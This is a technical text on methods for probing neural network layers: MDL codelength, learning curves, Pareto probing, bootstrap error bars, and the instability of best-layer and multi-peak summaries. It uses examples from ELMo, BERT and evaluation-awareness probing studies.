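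If the blocks end at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items, the online codelength is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

Alice never sends the probe's weights, because Bob can compute them himself. Instead, the extra bits needed to send the early labels reflect how hard the probe is to learn.

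Take 1,000 balanced true/false labels in three blocks, and two layers that differ only in how quickly a probe learns from them:

| Block | Labels | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: total | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.3 | 90 | 0.8 | 240 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | | 250 | | 400 |

By the third block, the two layers have the same log loss, but layer B's codelength is 150 bits longer. Sending the labels at one bit each would take 1,000 bits, so the compression (the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength) is 4 for layer A and 2.5 for layer B.

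If the final probe's log loss on new items is also 0.1 bits per label, that probe could encode 1,000 labels in 100 bits. The remaining 150 bits for layer A and 300 for layer B come from having to learn the probe from the data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call this remainder the excess description length. Voita and Titov instead subtract the final probe's loss on its training data, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls that version the regret. Held-out loss is the better choice for linear probes because training loss can be near zero when there are more dimensions than examples, and almost the whole codelength would then be attributed to learning.

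The excess should appear next to the final loss, because the excess is near zero both when a probe learns immediately from a layer and when it never learns anything from it.

### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe first and then the labels. Exact weights would take too many bits, so she describes each weight by a probability distribution. The codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\ell(\theta)\right]$$

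Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the total log loss, in bits, of the probe $p_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ on all $n$ labels. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and Alice chooses the distribution $\beta$ to minimise the total. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the expected number needed to send the labels. A weight that can vary widely without spoiling the predictions needs little precision, so Alice can send it in few bits.

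The two codes look unrelated, but they estimate the same quantity. By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\log_2 \int \alpha(\theta)\, p_\theta(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n})\, d\theta \;=\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1},\, h_{1:i})$$

The variational codelength is an upper bound on the left side. The right side is an online code with one label per block, where each prediction averages over all possible probes, weighted by how well they fit the labels so far. So if a probe can learn a regularity from few examples, a simple probe can also express it. Ordinary training only approximates the average over probes.

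Voita and Titov found that variational and online codes mostly agreed on a language model. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) had found that variational codes compressed much worse than online codes on image tasks, which Voita and Titov suspect was due to the particular variational method. The online code is the easier default because it uses an ordinary probe trained in the usual way.

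### Three layers of ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using part-of-speech tags and the random per-word tags from Hewitt and Liang's control task as labels. They had about 950,000 training labels. Layer 0 is the word embedding.

| Layer | Accuracy (%): real | Accuracy (%): random | Online codelength (kilobits): real | Online codelength (kilobits): random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
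| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for random tags than for real ones, so selectivity is negative. However, the codelength for random tags is 1.75 times that for real ones. A probe on the embedding can eventually memorise each word's random tag, but it has to learn every word separately, and each one adds to the codelength. Real tags follow patterns that the probe can learn early. Its remaining errors on real tags are probably on words whose tag depends on the context.

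The accuracies of layers 1 and 2 are too close to rank. Layer 1 led with one random seed, 97.48% to 97.31%, and layer 2 led with another, 97.48% to 97.38%. But layer 2's codelength is 20% longer than layer 1's, and their codelengths stayed well separated across all five seeds.

Codelength on the random tags increases with depth because word identity becomes harder to decode, which is also why control accuracy falls. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength would therefore make layer 2 look best, even though its real codelength is longer than layer 1's. The two codelengths should be plotted as separate curves, like real and control accuracy.

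These experiments used nonlinear probes. The main one had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and Voita and Titov repeated the test with nine others that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In eight of the ten settings, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for random tags than for real ones. Online codelength for real tags ranked the layers in the same order in all ten settings, with 163 to 173 kilobits at layer 0, 87 to 96 at layer 1, and 107 to 116 at layer 2.

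Codelengths are comparable across layers only if the probe is the same. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength needs no search for probe settings, which holds for the ranking of the layers, but the control codelengths varied a lot with these settings. At layer 1, they ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and the highest exceeds the main probe's 717 at layer 2.

### Trained and untrained layers

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights above them. The table gives online codelengths in kilobits for seven tasks. The accuracies are for layer 1.

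| Task | Accuracy (%): trained / random | Embedding | Trained layer 1 | Trained layer 2 | Random layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 216 | 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 680 | 1,081 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 82 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 26 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 245 | 365 |
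| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 55 | 65 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 69.1 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

For parts of speech, the random layer is only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its codelength is 53% longer. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, since the random layer's error rate is 4.3% against the trained layer's 2.2%, a larger relative gap than the one in codelength.

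The table also contains exceptions to two of Voita and Titov's general statements. Their statement that even random layers give better results than the embedding alone fails for coreference, where the random layer's online codelength is longer. Their statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all tasks holds for the variational code, but with the online code layer 2 is slightly better for named entities and relations. Differences of a few percent between layers are therefore too small to interpret.

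### Dataset size, block schedule and other influences

The best layer can depend on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports codelengths for the same ELMo task with two dataset sizes. With 461 items, layer 0 had the shortest codelength at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 items, layer 1 had the shortest at 52,649 nats, followed by layer 2 at 65,469 and layer 0 at 92,403.

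Compression still depends on the number of labels, even though it is normalized by the uniform codelength. If the three-block example continued for another 9,000 labels at 0.1 bits each, the codelengths would be 1,150 bits for layer A and 1,300 for layer B. Compression would rise from 4 to 8.7 for layer A and from 2.5 to 7.7 for layer B, although neither layer had changed. All the layers on one curve should therefore be scored on the same items.

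The uniform code is also too easy to beat when the classes are unequal. If 90% of labels are positive, a probe that always predicts a 90% chance of positive needs 0.47 bits per label, which gives a compression of 2.1 without using the activations. The entropy of the labels is a better reference.

The block schedule matters because the probe isn't updated while Alice is sending a block. Larger blocks usually lengthen the code, especially at layers where the probe is still improving quickly. Voita and Titov use eleven blocks. The first holds 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the share sent so far. With 2,000 texts, the first block would contain only two, so a small dataset needs a larger first block.

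When probes on different layers converge to similar losses, nearly all the difference in their codelengths comes from the early blocks. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) shows this with images made of three superimposed handwritten digits, one red, one green and one blue. The label was the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks that saw one, two or all three colours performed about equally well on held-out images. But the codelength was about 300 nats shorter for the network that saw only red, and most of this gap arose in the first 2,000 images. Codelength can therefore detect a layer that mixes the label with irrelevant information, but the evidence comes from probes trained on very little data.

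Probes trained on few examples are often overconfident, and a few confident mistakes can push the codelength of an early block above one bit per binary label. Bornschein and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of the data available at each stage to recalibrate the network. The regularization penalty may also need adjusting as the training set grows. If the software sums the loss over examples, a fixed $\lambda$ has ten times as much relative weight with 100 examples as with 1,000.

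The order of the items also affects the result. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders. Items that share a question or subject should go in the same block, because otherwise the probe can save bits on later blocks by memorising.

Codelength doesn't always distinguish models with similar accuracy. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) removed increasing shares of the weights from CoVe, a recurrent network trained to translate English into German, and probed each version for constituents, such as noun phrases. Codelength was indistinguishable across versions with a translation loss between 1.9 and 2.5. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was indistinguishable only over a narrower range.

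Nikoulina and colleagues suggest that the better versions contain more information than the probe needs. The result could also be correct, since nobody knows whether these versions differ in how they encode constituents. The probe's input also included word embeddings with no weights removed, which may have hidden some of the damage.

### Fix the target loss instead of the dataset

Whitney and colleagues avoid the dependence on dataset size by choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and measuring what it takes to reach it. Let $L(i)$ be the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples. Their two measures are

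$$\text{surplus description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\bigl(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon\bigr), \qquad \text{sample complexity} = \min\{\,i : L(i) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach the target loss, and surplus description length adds up the loss above that target along the way. In the three-block example, a target of 0.1 bits gives surpluses of about 150 bits for layer A and 300 for layer B. More data at the same loss would not change either surplus.

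On the larger dataset with a target of 0.1 nats, ELMo's layer 1 reached the target with 237,967 examples and layer 2 with 474,838, while layer 0 never reached it. The surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio for codelength was 1.2, which is smaller because codelength includes the loss that both layers have in common and the surplus leaves it out. With 461 examples, no layer reached the target, so the method gave only lower bounds and could not rank the layers.

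The weakness is that the result depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. The final losses were 0.08 nats for layer 1 and 0.09 for layer 2, so a target of 0.085 would have given only a lower bound for layer 2. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its validation loss as the target, but that loss may be lower than a linear probe can reach at any layer. For a layer-wise curve, a target that most layers reach is more useful, with the results for the other layers marked as lower bounds.

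### Plot accuracy against probe complexity

Another option is to keep all the training data and vary the probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises the representation in one number. Pimentel and colleagues warn against reporting that number without the frontier itself.

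For linear probes with several classes, *Pareto Probing* measures complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With two classes, the matrix is a single vector $w$. Its rank is always 1, so only varying the nuclear-norm penalty can produce a curve of accuracy against complexity. The nuclear norm is then the length of $w$, which depends on the scale of the activations, so they must be standardised first. The paper's other measure, which works for any probe, is how accurately the probe fits shuffled labels on the training set.

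Neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible criterion alone. If only simplicity counted, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging would be a one-hot vector, which only identifies the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm.

Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary was already 72% to 87% accurate. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the sentence's grammatical tree, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT scored highest in four of the five languages, all except Marathi.

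They also object that a variational codelength depends on the prior, which a researcher could choose to favour certain probes. The online code needs no explicit prior, but the penalty and training procedure influence its length in a similar way. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a simpler version of the complexity sweep on models that control robots. It widens the probe's hidden layer step by step and checks whether accuracy improves more on real labels than on shuffled ones.

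### The cost at every layer, and when a learning curve is enough

The large model has to process the texts only once, as for any other probe. Voita and Titov's schedule then takes ten fits per layer, or 330 for a model with 33 places to probe. Most of these fits are small, and the ten training sets add up to about 100% of the data. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the ten fits together take about as long as one ordinary fit. Averaging over five orderings of the data multiplies the training time by five. Whitney and colleagues needed about an hour on one GPU for their three ELMo layers, with nearly half a million items and four resampled datasets.

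Bornschein and colleagues reduce the compute needed for large networks by training one network continuously and replaying earlier examples, instead of retraining from scratch at each block. This is rarely necessary for a linear probe, because refitting takes little compute and a penalised logistic regression has only one solution.

A plain learning curve is often enough. The researcher trains the probe on, for example, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 examples and measures log loss on one fixed test set, which is less noisy than measuring it on a small next block of data. If one layer has lower loss at every size, it will rank first or tie for first on codelength, surplus description length and sample complexity. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much data the user expects to have, which a single number would not show. Codelength is most useful when there are too many layers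 to compare whole learning curves, or when final accuracy is at its ceiling in every layer.

### Codelength in studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) probed a small forecasting model, Chronos-Bolt, for the frequency of sine waves. They reported the space saving, 1 minus the ratio of online to uniform codelength. On seven two-class tasks, the saving was close to 1 after all four decoder blocks and lower at the output layer, especially for low frequencies. Random labels gave savings of zero or less.

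Accuracy followed the same pattern, near perfect in the four blocks and averaging 0.957 at the output, so codelength added little here. Space saving also has a ceiling, so values of 0.98 and 0.99 look alike on a plot even though the codelength at 0.98 is twice that at 0.99. Plotting raw codelengths on a logarithmic axis would show more about the four blocks.

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used online codelength to measure how well each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and JINA, a document retrieval model, encodes gender. They probed representations of short biographies and compared each layer with a baseline from the same architecture with random weights. Compression fell with depth, dropped below the baseline close to the last layers, and then rose to its maximum at the final layer. They suggest that the models first suppress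 gender and later reintroduce it. But layers with random weights preserve word identity well, and a few words such as "she" may be enough to reveal gender. The dip could therefore come from a general loss of word identity with depth. A control task by word type would help to test this.

*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression to compare how models encode the sounds of different languages, arguing that it corrects for dataset size. But the extended example shows that adding data alone can more than double compression, so such comparisons need equal numbers of items. Researchers have also used the online code for purposes other than comparing layers. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) replaces the activations with importance scores for words to test how informative an explanation is. Donoway and colleagues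 apply excess description length to fine-tuning, to distinguish drawing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one.

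## Draw the layer-wise curve with its uncertainty, and summarise it

Whatever the metric, each point on the layer-wise curve is an estimate from a finite set of items, and another sample of items would have given a somewhat different curve. Error bars show how much the estimates would vary from sample to sample. They matter most near the top of the curve, because many layers there are nearly equal and researchers usually report the best layer or its score.

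### The error bar at one layer

The standard error of an AUC depends on the AUC itself, $A$, and on the numbers of positives and negatives, $P$ and $N$. A widely used approximation by Hanley and McNeil, which assumes exponentially distributed scores, is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (P-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (N-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{PN}$$

For an AUC of 0.95 with 100 items per class, the numerator is 0.05 + 0.22 + 2.29 = 2.56. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.016, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal variances in both classes would give a standard error of 0.014. Treating the 10,000 positive–negative pairs as independent would give only 0.002, which is too small because one badly scored item affects all 100 pairs that contain it.

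The bootstrap works for any metric and assumes no particular distribution. The researcher resamples the held-out items with replacement, keeping the number in each class fixed, and recomputes the metric. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If several items share a question or a subject, the researcher should resample whole groups. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probed networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One of its test sets, for Alzheimer's disease, had 159 five-second windows from only four people. Resampling individual windows would probably make the interval far too narrow, though resampling only four people gives a crude one.

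Rerunning a probe with new random seeds doesn't replace resampling the data. On a fixed split, a linear probe on a trained network gives the same score every time, so Jeon and colleagues print such scores without an error bar rather than with a zero-width one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports the standard deviation across cross-validation folds, which isn't a standard error. It describes how much the score varies between test sets a fifth the size of the full dataset, and the probes trained for each fold share most of their training data.

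Bootstrap intervals can understate uncertainty in two ways. If every positive outscores every negative at a layer, every resample has an AUC of 1 and the interval has zero width. Resampling held-out items also leaves the probe fixed, so it misses the variation that a different training set would cause. Repeating the whole procedure over many random splits shows some of that variation. Resampling the full dataset before splitting it does not work, because copies of the same item then end up in both the training and test data.

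### Differences between layers

Suppose layer 14 has an AUC of 0.95 and layer 20 has 0.96. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $0.016 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.023. The 95% interval for the gap of 0.01 would then run from about −0.03 to +0.05. Excluding zero would take about 2,000 items per class.

The errors are not independent, though, because both layers are scored on the same items, and an ambiguous text tends to get a poor score at both. If the errors have a correlation of $r$, then

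$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.007, which is still too large to resolve a gap of 0.01, but a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.003, which is small enough. The researcher can avoid guessing $r$ by drawing a bootstrap sample of items, computing the AUC at every layer on that same sample, storing the whole curve, and repeating. Subtracting one layer's AUC from another's within each curve gives the distribution of their difference. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used a paired bootstrap of this kind to compare a method that combines layers with a probe on the last layer, and found p < 0.001 in all nine conditions.

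Readers can't judge the difference between two layers by whether their error bars overlap. Each layer's error bar includes variation that all layers share, so two bars can overlap widely even when one layer performs better than the other in nearly every resample.

The usual band has 95% coverage for each layer separately, so over 33 layers about 1.6 intervals will miss their true value on average. To get a band that contains the whole true curve 95% of the time, the researcher measures each layer's deviation in units of that layer's standard error and records the largest one in each resample. The 95th percentile of these maxima then replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for the standard errors.

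### The best of many layers is partly lucky

Suppose all 32 layers of a network have a true AUC of 0.95, and each layer's estimate has a standard error of 0.016. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 estimates would be about 0.983 on average, which is 0.033 above the true AUC. If the errors of every two layers had a correlation of 0.9, most of the error would be shared and wouldn't affect which layer has the highest estimate, so the average excess over the true AUC would shrink to about 0.010.

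*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) splits its words into three folds and picks the layer for each fold by accuracy on the other two. The highest point of the curve exceeded the accuracy obtained this way by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* puts the bias from selecting the highest point at 0.010 or less.

Jeon and colleagues found a larger effect. They compared the best test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. Across 36 combinations of benchmark, model and initialisation, including both trained and untrained models, the difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer chosen by test score seemed to beat the output layer, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer.

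Luck in the test score is probably only part of the explanation. For one model on the Alzheimer's data, the lead over the output layer went from +0.006 to −0.139 when the layer was chosen on validation data instead of test data. The output layer was among the candidates, so the layer that scored best on the validation data must have been much worse on the test data. With so few people in each set, the validation choice is unreliable too, and the average of 0.034 combines the optimism from choosing on test data with the mistakes from choosing on validation data. It does show that the best layer couldn't be identified from either set.

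When data is scarce, nested cross-validation makes fuller use of it than one fixed validation set. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation on 444 programming tasks, with probes that predict whether a model's code will be correct. For each of 50 outer splits, an inner cross-validation on the training part chooses the layer and the penalty, and this choice is scored once on the outer test part. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Because the chosen layer varies, the average test score measures the performance of the selection procedure rather than of layer 30.

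The selected layers often vary between runs even when the score is stable. *BLADE* (2026) selects four layers to judge whether a model has already reasoned enough to answer. Across ten runs on the same data split, the selected sets overlapped little and the rankings of the layers were nearly uncorrelated, yet AUC hardly changed. The paper suggests that the information is spread redundantly across layers, which is plausible because a residual stream carries earlier layers' outputs forward.

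If no data can be spared for choosing a layer, the researcher can use the highest value on the curve and calculate the floor in the same way. The researcher computes the whole curve for each shuffled labelling or random direction, records its highest value, and then compares the observed peak with the distribution of these maxima. If the observed AUCs are folded, the AUCs in these curves have to be folded too. With 100 items per class and uninformative scores, the highest folded AUC over 32 independent layers would average about 0.60. Correlation between layers lowers this average, but it stays above 0.5.

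A comparison between models should also use the same number of candidate layers in each. Preliminary runs for *Character Information in Language Models* probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances to get a high maximum. The final version probes twelve evenly spaced layers in every model.

### A published score that followed the prompt

Valentin Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026) examines what a maximum over layers can hide in studies of evaluation awareness, which Heidari and colleagues also probed with difference-of-means directions. The usual score is the largest value of $\lvert \mathrm{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert$ over all layers. Two earlier studies used this score to test whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and found opposite trends.

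Noël wrote six instructions that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as real use, and crossed them to get 36 pairs. The task texts were the same for every pair. The activations came from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the test set had 400 items. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs, and was positive for 21 of them and negative for 15. One evaluation instruction gave a correlation of +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on which real-use instruction it was paired with.

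The slopes were reproducible, even though the correlation was over only four models. When Noël estimated each pair's slope on separate halves of the test items, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.87 after correction for the smaller samples. Two other model families also had both positive and negative slopes, although 67% of the pairs were positive in one and 83% in the other.

The paper then divides the variance of the score among its sources. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it, and the interaction of model and prompt for far more, meaning that different prompts rank the models differently. Reliability in comparing models is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is a conventional standard. The usual design with one prompt scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, and unlimited prompts to 0.541. About nine prompts would be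 enough to reach 0.80, but only if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest.

Unstated implementation details mattered even more. Noël built 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description. The versions differed in which layers enter the maximum, whether whitespace and start tokens count towards the average over tokens, whether long prompts are cut, and how the file marks line endings. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest share of any source. The percentages depend on the versions Noël wrote and on four models from one family (in OLMo-2, the models' share was 13.1%), so they don't transfer to other studies. But during the project, a difference in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

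To compute the floor, Noël built directions with random signs, as *SteerCheck* does, and took the maximum over layers, as in the original method. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values and exceeded them in two of the eight cases. For the smallest model, the published value of 0.211 was 2.1 standard deviations above the floor of 0.148 in one format, but only 0.2 standard deviations above the floor of 0.206 in the other. No model's published value was at least two standard deviations above its floor in both formats. The floor is high partly because the test set is easy to separate by wording. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.993 on it.

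The location of the peak was less stable than its height. Resampling the items moved the peak layer across a median of 26% of the network's depth and up to 83%, while the peak AUC stayed between 0.675 and 0.873. One of the two earlier studies had concluded that the peak's relative depth shifts with model size. That may be true, but Noël shows that the peak layer is too unstable to establish it.

The one published claim that survived was Chaudhary and colleagues' report that the score rises with model size, with a correlation of 0.600 over 15 models. The correlation was still 0.561 after subtracting the part of the score that comes from taking a maximum over layers, because that part, though about 30% of the typical score, hardly varied with size. Noël could not apply the random-sign test to those 15 models, and the original study used one prompt design, so the result has passed only the milder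 of the two tests.

### Which summaries stay stable on a plateau

The peak layer is unstable when the top of the curve is flat, but other summaries use more of the curve. In a hypothetical network with layers 0 to 32, AUC rises in equal steps from 0.5 at layer 0 to 0.95 at layer 12 and then stays there. In a second network, the same rise takes until layer 16. The last column gives the standard deviation for the first network, assuming a standard error of 0.016 at each layer and a correlation of 0.9 between layers.

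| Summary | Rise ends at layer 12 | Rise ends at layer 16 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | anywhere from 12 to 32 | anywhere from 16 to 32 | 6 layers |
| Steepest step | anywhere from 1 to 12 | anywhere from 1 to 16 | 3.4 layers |
| First layer above 0.90 (interpolated) | 10.7 | 14.2 | 0.4 layers |
| Centre of gravity of AUC − 0.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 0.1 layers |
| Expected layer, weighted by gain | 6.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 layers |
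| Mean AUC over layers | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.015 |

The peak and the steepest step are both maxima, so when several candidates are nearly equal, small errors decide which one is chosen. The steepest step is reliable only if the curve has a real jump. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports such a jump with last-token activations. AUC rises by 0.38 to 0.41 between layer 0 and layer 1 in all its models, which is most of the total rise. The paper also reports that peak depth grows with model size, from 39% of the depth in a model with 3 billion parameters to 64% in one with 4 billion. This finding is much weaker than the jump at layer 1, because the models come from different families and all the best layers have AUCs above 0.98.

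The first layer to score above a set level is a stable summary if that level lies on the steep part of the curve. In the example, a level of 0.95 would be as unstable as the peak layer, since chance decides which plateau layer crosses it first. When models plateau at different scores, it is fairer to use the first layer to complete a fixed share of the rise, such as 80% of the way from the floor to the plateau. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) instead uses changes in accuracy between neighbouring layers. Its "jumping point" marks a noticeable boost in accuracy, and its "converging point" marks where accuracy levels off or starts to fall. A deeper network can spread the same rise over more layers, so it may have no noticeable jump between any two of them.

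The centre of gravity hardly moves under resampling, but it lies at layer 19, in the middle of the plateau, where the AUC barely changes. Delaying the end of the rise by four layers shifts it by only 0.8 layers, because it mostly reflects how long the plateau lasts. The mean AUC (the area under the layer-wise curve divided by its length) doesn't give a location, and a high early plateau can yield the same mean as a late, higher peak. The mean is useful for comparing two models on the same items, because they then share most of the error, which cancels in the difference.

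The expected layer averages the layers by how much each adds to the score. With $A_\ell$ for the score at layer $\ell$ and $L$ for the last layer, it can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,(A_\ell - A_{\ell-1})}{A_L - A_0} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (A_L - A_\ell)}{A_L - A_0}$$

The weakness of this summary is that every term on the right contains the last layer's score. If AUC fell by 0.05 at layer 32 alone, the expected layer would drop from 6.5 to 3.3. The final layers of language models often score lower, so this summary is unsuitable for an ordinary curve with a separate probe at each layer.

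Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) introduced the expected layer in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, for a different kind of curve. Their probe for layer $\ell$ takes a weighted mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ as input. Each probe therefore has strictly more information than the one before, and the score generally rises with $\ell$, although overfitting lowered it slightly in the last one or two layers. They also trained one probe on a mix of all the layers and took the average layer number under its learned weights, which they called the centre of gravity.

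On BERT-large, which has 24 layers, both summaries put linguistic tasks in roughly the traditional order, from parts of speech through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. But the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that the probe can classify many examples early from shallow cues, but needs later layers for harder ones. Both summaries could be right, since the expected layer reflects the typical example, while the weights show where the probe finds the most useful version of the information.

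A centre of gravity near the middle can also mean that the weights don't favour any particular layers. For semantic relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform, and uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of exactly 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights depart from uniform. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) adds that such weights come only from training data, so they don't indicate which layers matter on unseen data. But it found that the weights rise and fall smoothly with depth even though the probe isn't given the order of the layers, which suggests that they aren't just noise.

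Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, likewise object to concentrating on the best layers, and propose measuring where the information emerges. For most plots, it is enough to report the layer at which the curve completes a set share of its rise, with its bootstrap interval, and the range of layers within a fixed margin of the best one, such as 0.01 AUC. When the curve has a plateau, this range will be long, which describes the plateau correctly.

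### Curves with several peaks: concept allocation zones

All these summaries assume one rise and one plateau. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, published in May and heavily revised in August, argues that many curves have several peaks and proposes to describe each one. The method needs no trained probe. At each layer $l$, it computes the separation between two classes of text,

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0\right)}}$$

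where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means at that layer and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ the covariances within the classes. Coherence is the share of the total variance that lies along the first principal component of all activations. Velocity is the change in $S$ from one layer to the next after averaging over three layers.

A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers around one peak of $S$, bounded by the troughs on either side. The zones cover the whole network, from the first layer to the last. Their final boundaries do not depend on velocity. A score ranks the zones by the peak's height above the higher of its two troughs, by coherence, and by width. In Pythia-1.4B, the contrast for temporal order has peaks at layers 4 and 12 of 24. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept and model.

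With classes of equal size, $S^2$ is four times the Fisher ratio on whole activations. Like that ratio, it counts dimensions that a probe would ignore, so $S$ doesn't measure the separation that a probe achieves. A derivation in Noël's appendix shows that $S^2$ is also roughly the average squared $d'$ of random directions. A peak in $S$ therefore marks where the classes differ most relative to all other variation in the activations, which needn't be where a trained probe does best. Henry acknowledges that equal values of $S$ can occur with unequal separability. Coherence has a similar problem, because the main direction of variation may have nothing to do with the concept.

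The number of zones depends on the detector's settings. The detector accepts any peak that rises above its troughs by 0.5% of the curve's maximum, then merges zones if the trough between them is shallower than 3%. In GPT-2-XL, it finds ten zones across the seven concepts with the 0.5% threshold, but only seven, one for each concept, with a 10% threshold. For the credibility concept there, $S$ peaks at 1.17, so the 0.5% threshold is about 0.006. The standard error of $S$ with 250 texts per class is about 0.009 if the classes differ along a direction with 1% of the variance. Errors at neighbouring layers partly cancel, so small peaks may still be real, but only a paired bootstrap of the whole curve would show whether they are. Henry tested the weakest zones against shuffled data in only 5 of 28 models.

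The August version withdraws much of the first. The average number of zones was 3.4 in May, and it fell to 2.20 when Henry rebuilt the dataset. The main credibility peak in GPT-2-XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45 of 48. Henry also retracts these claims:

- that models place concepts in a consistent order of depth,
- that the concept's direction changes abruptly at the trough between two peaks,
- that the profile predicts whether a model encodes a concept redundantly,
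- that the best layer for extracting a direction depends on the type of attention,
- a finding about how instruction tuning changes the zones.

The paper also withdraws its conclusion that matching depths align across architectures and leaves the question to later work. None of its seven advance predictions is now confirmed.

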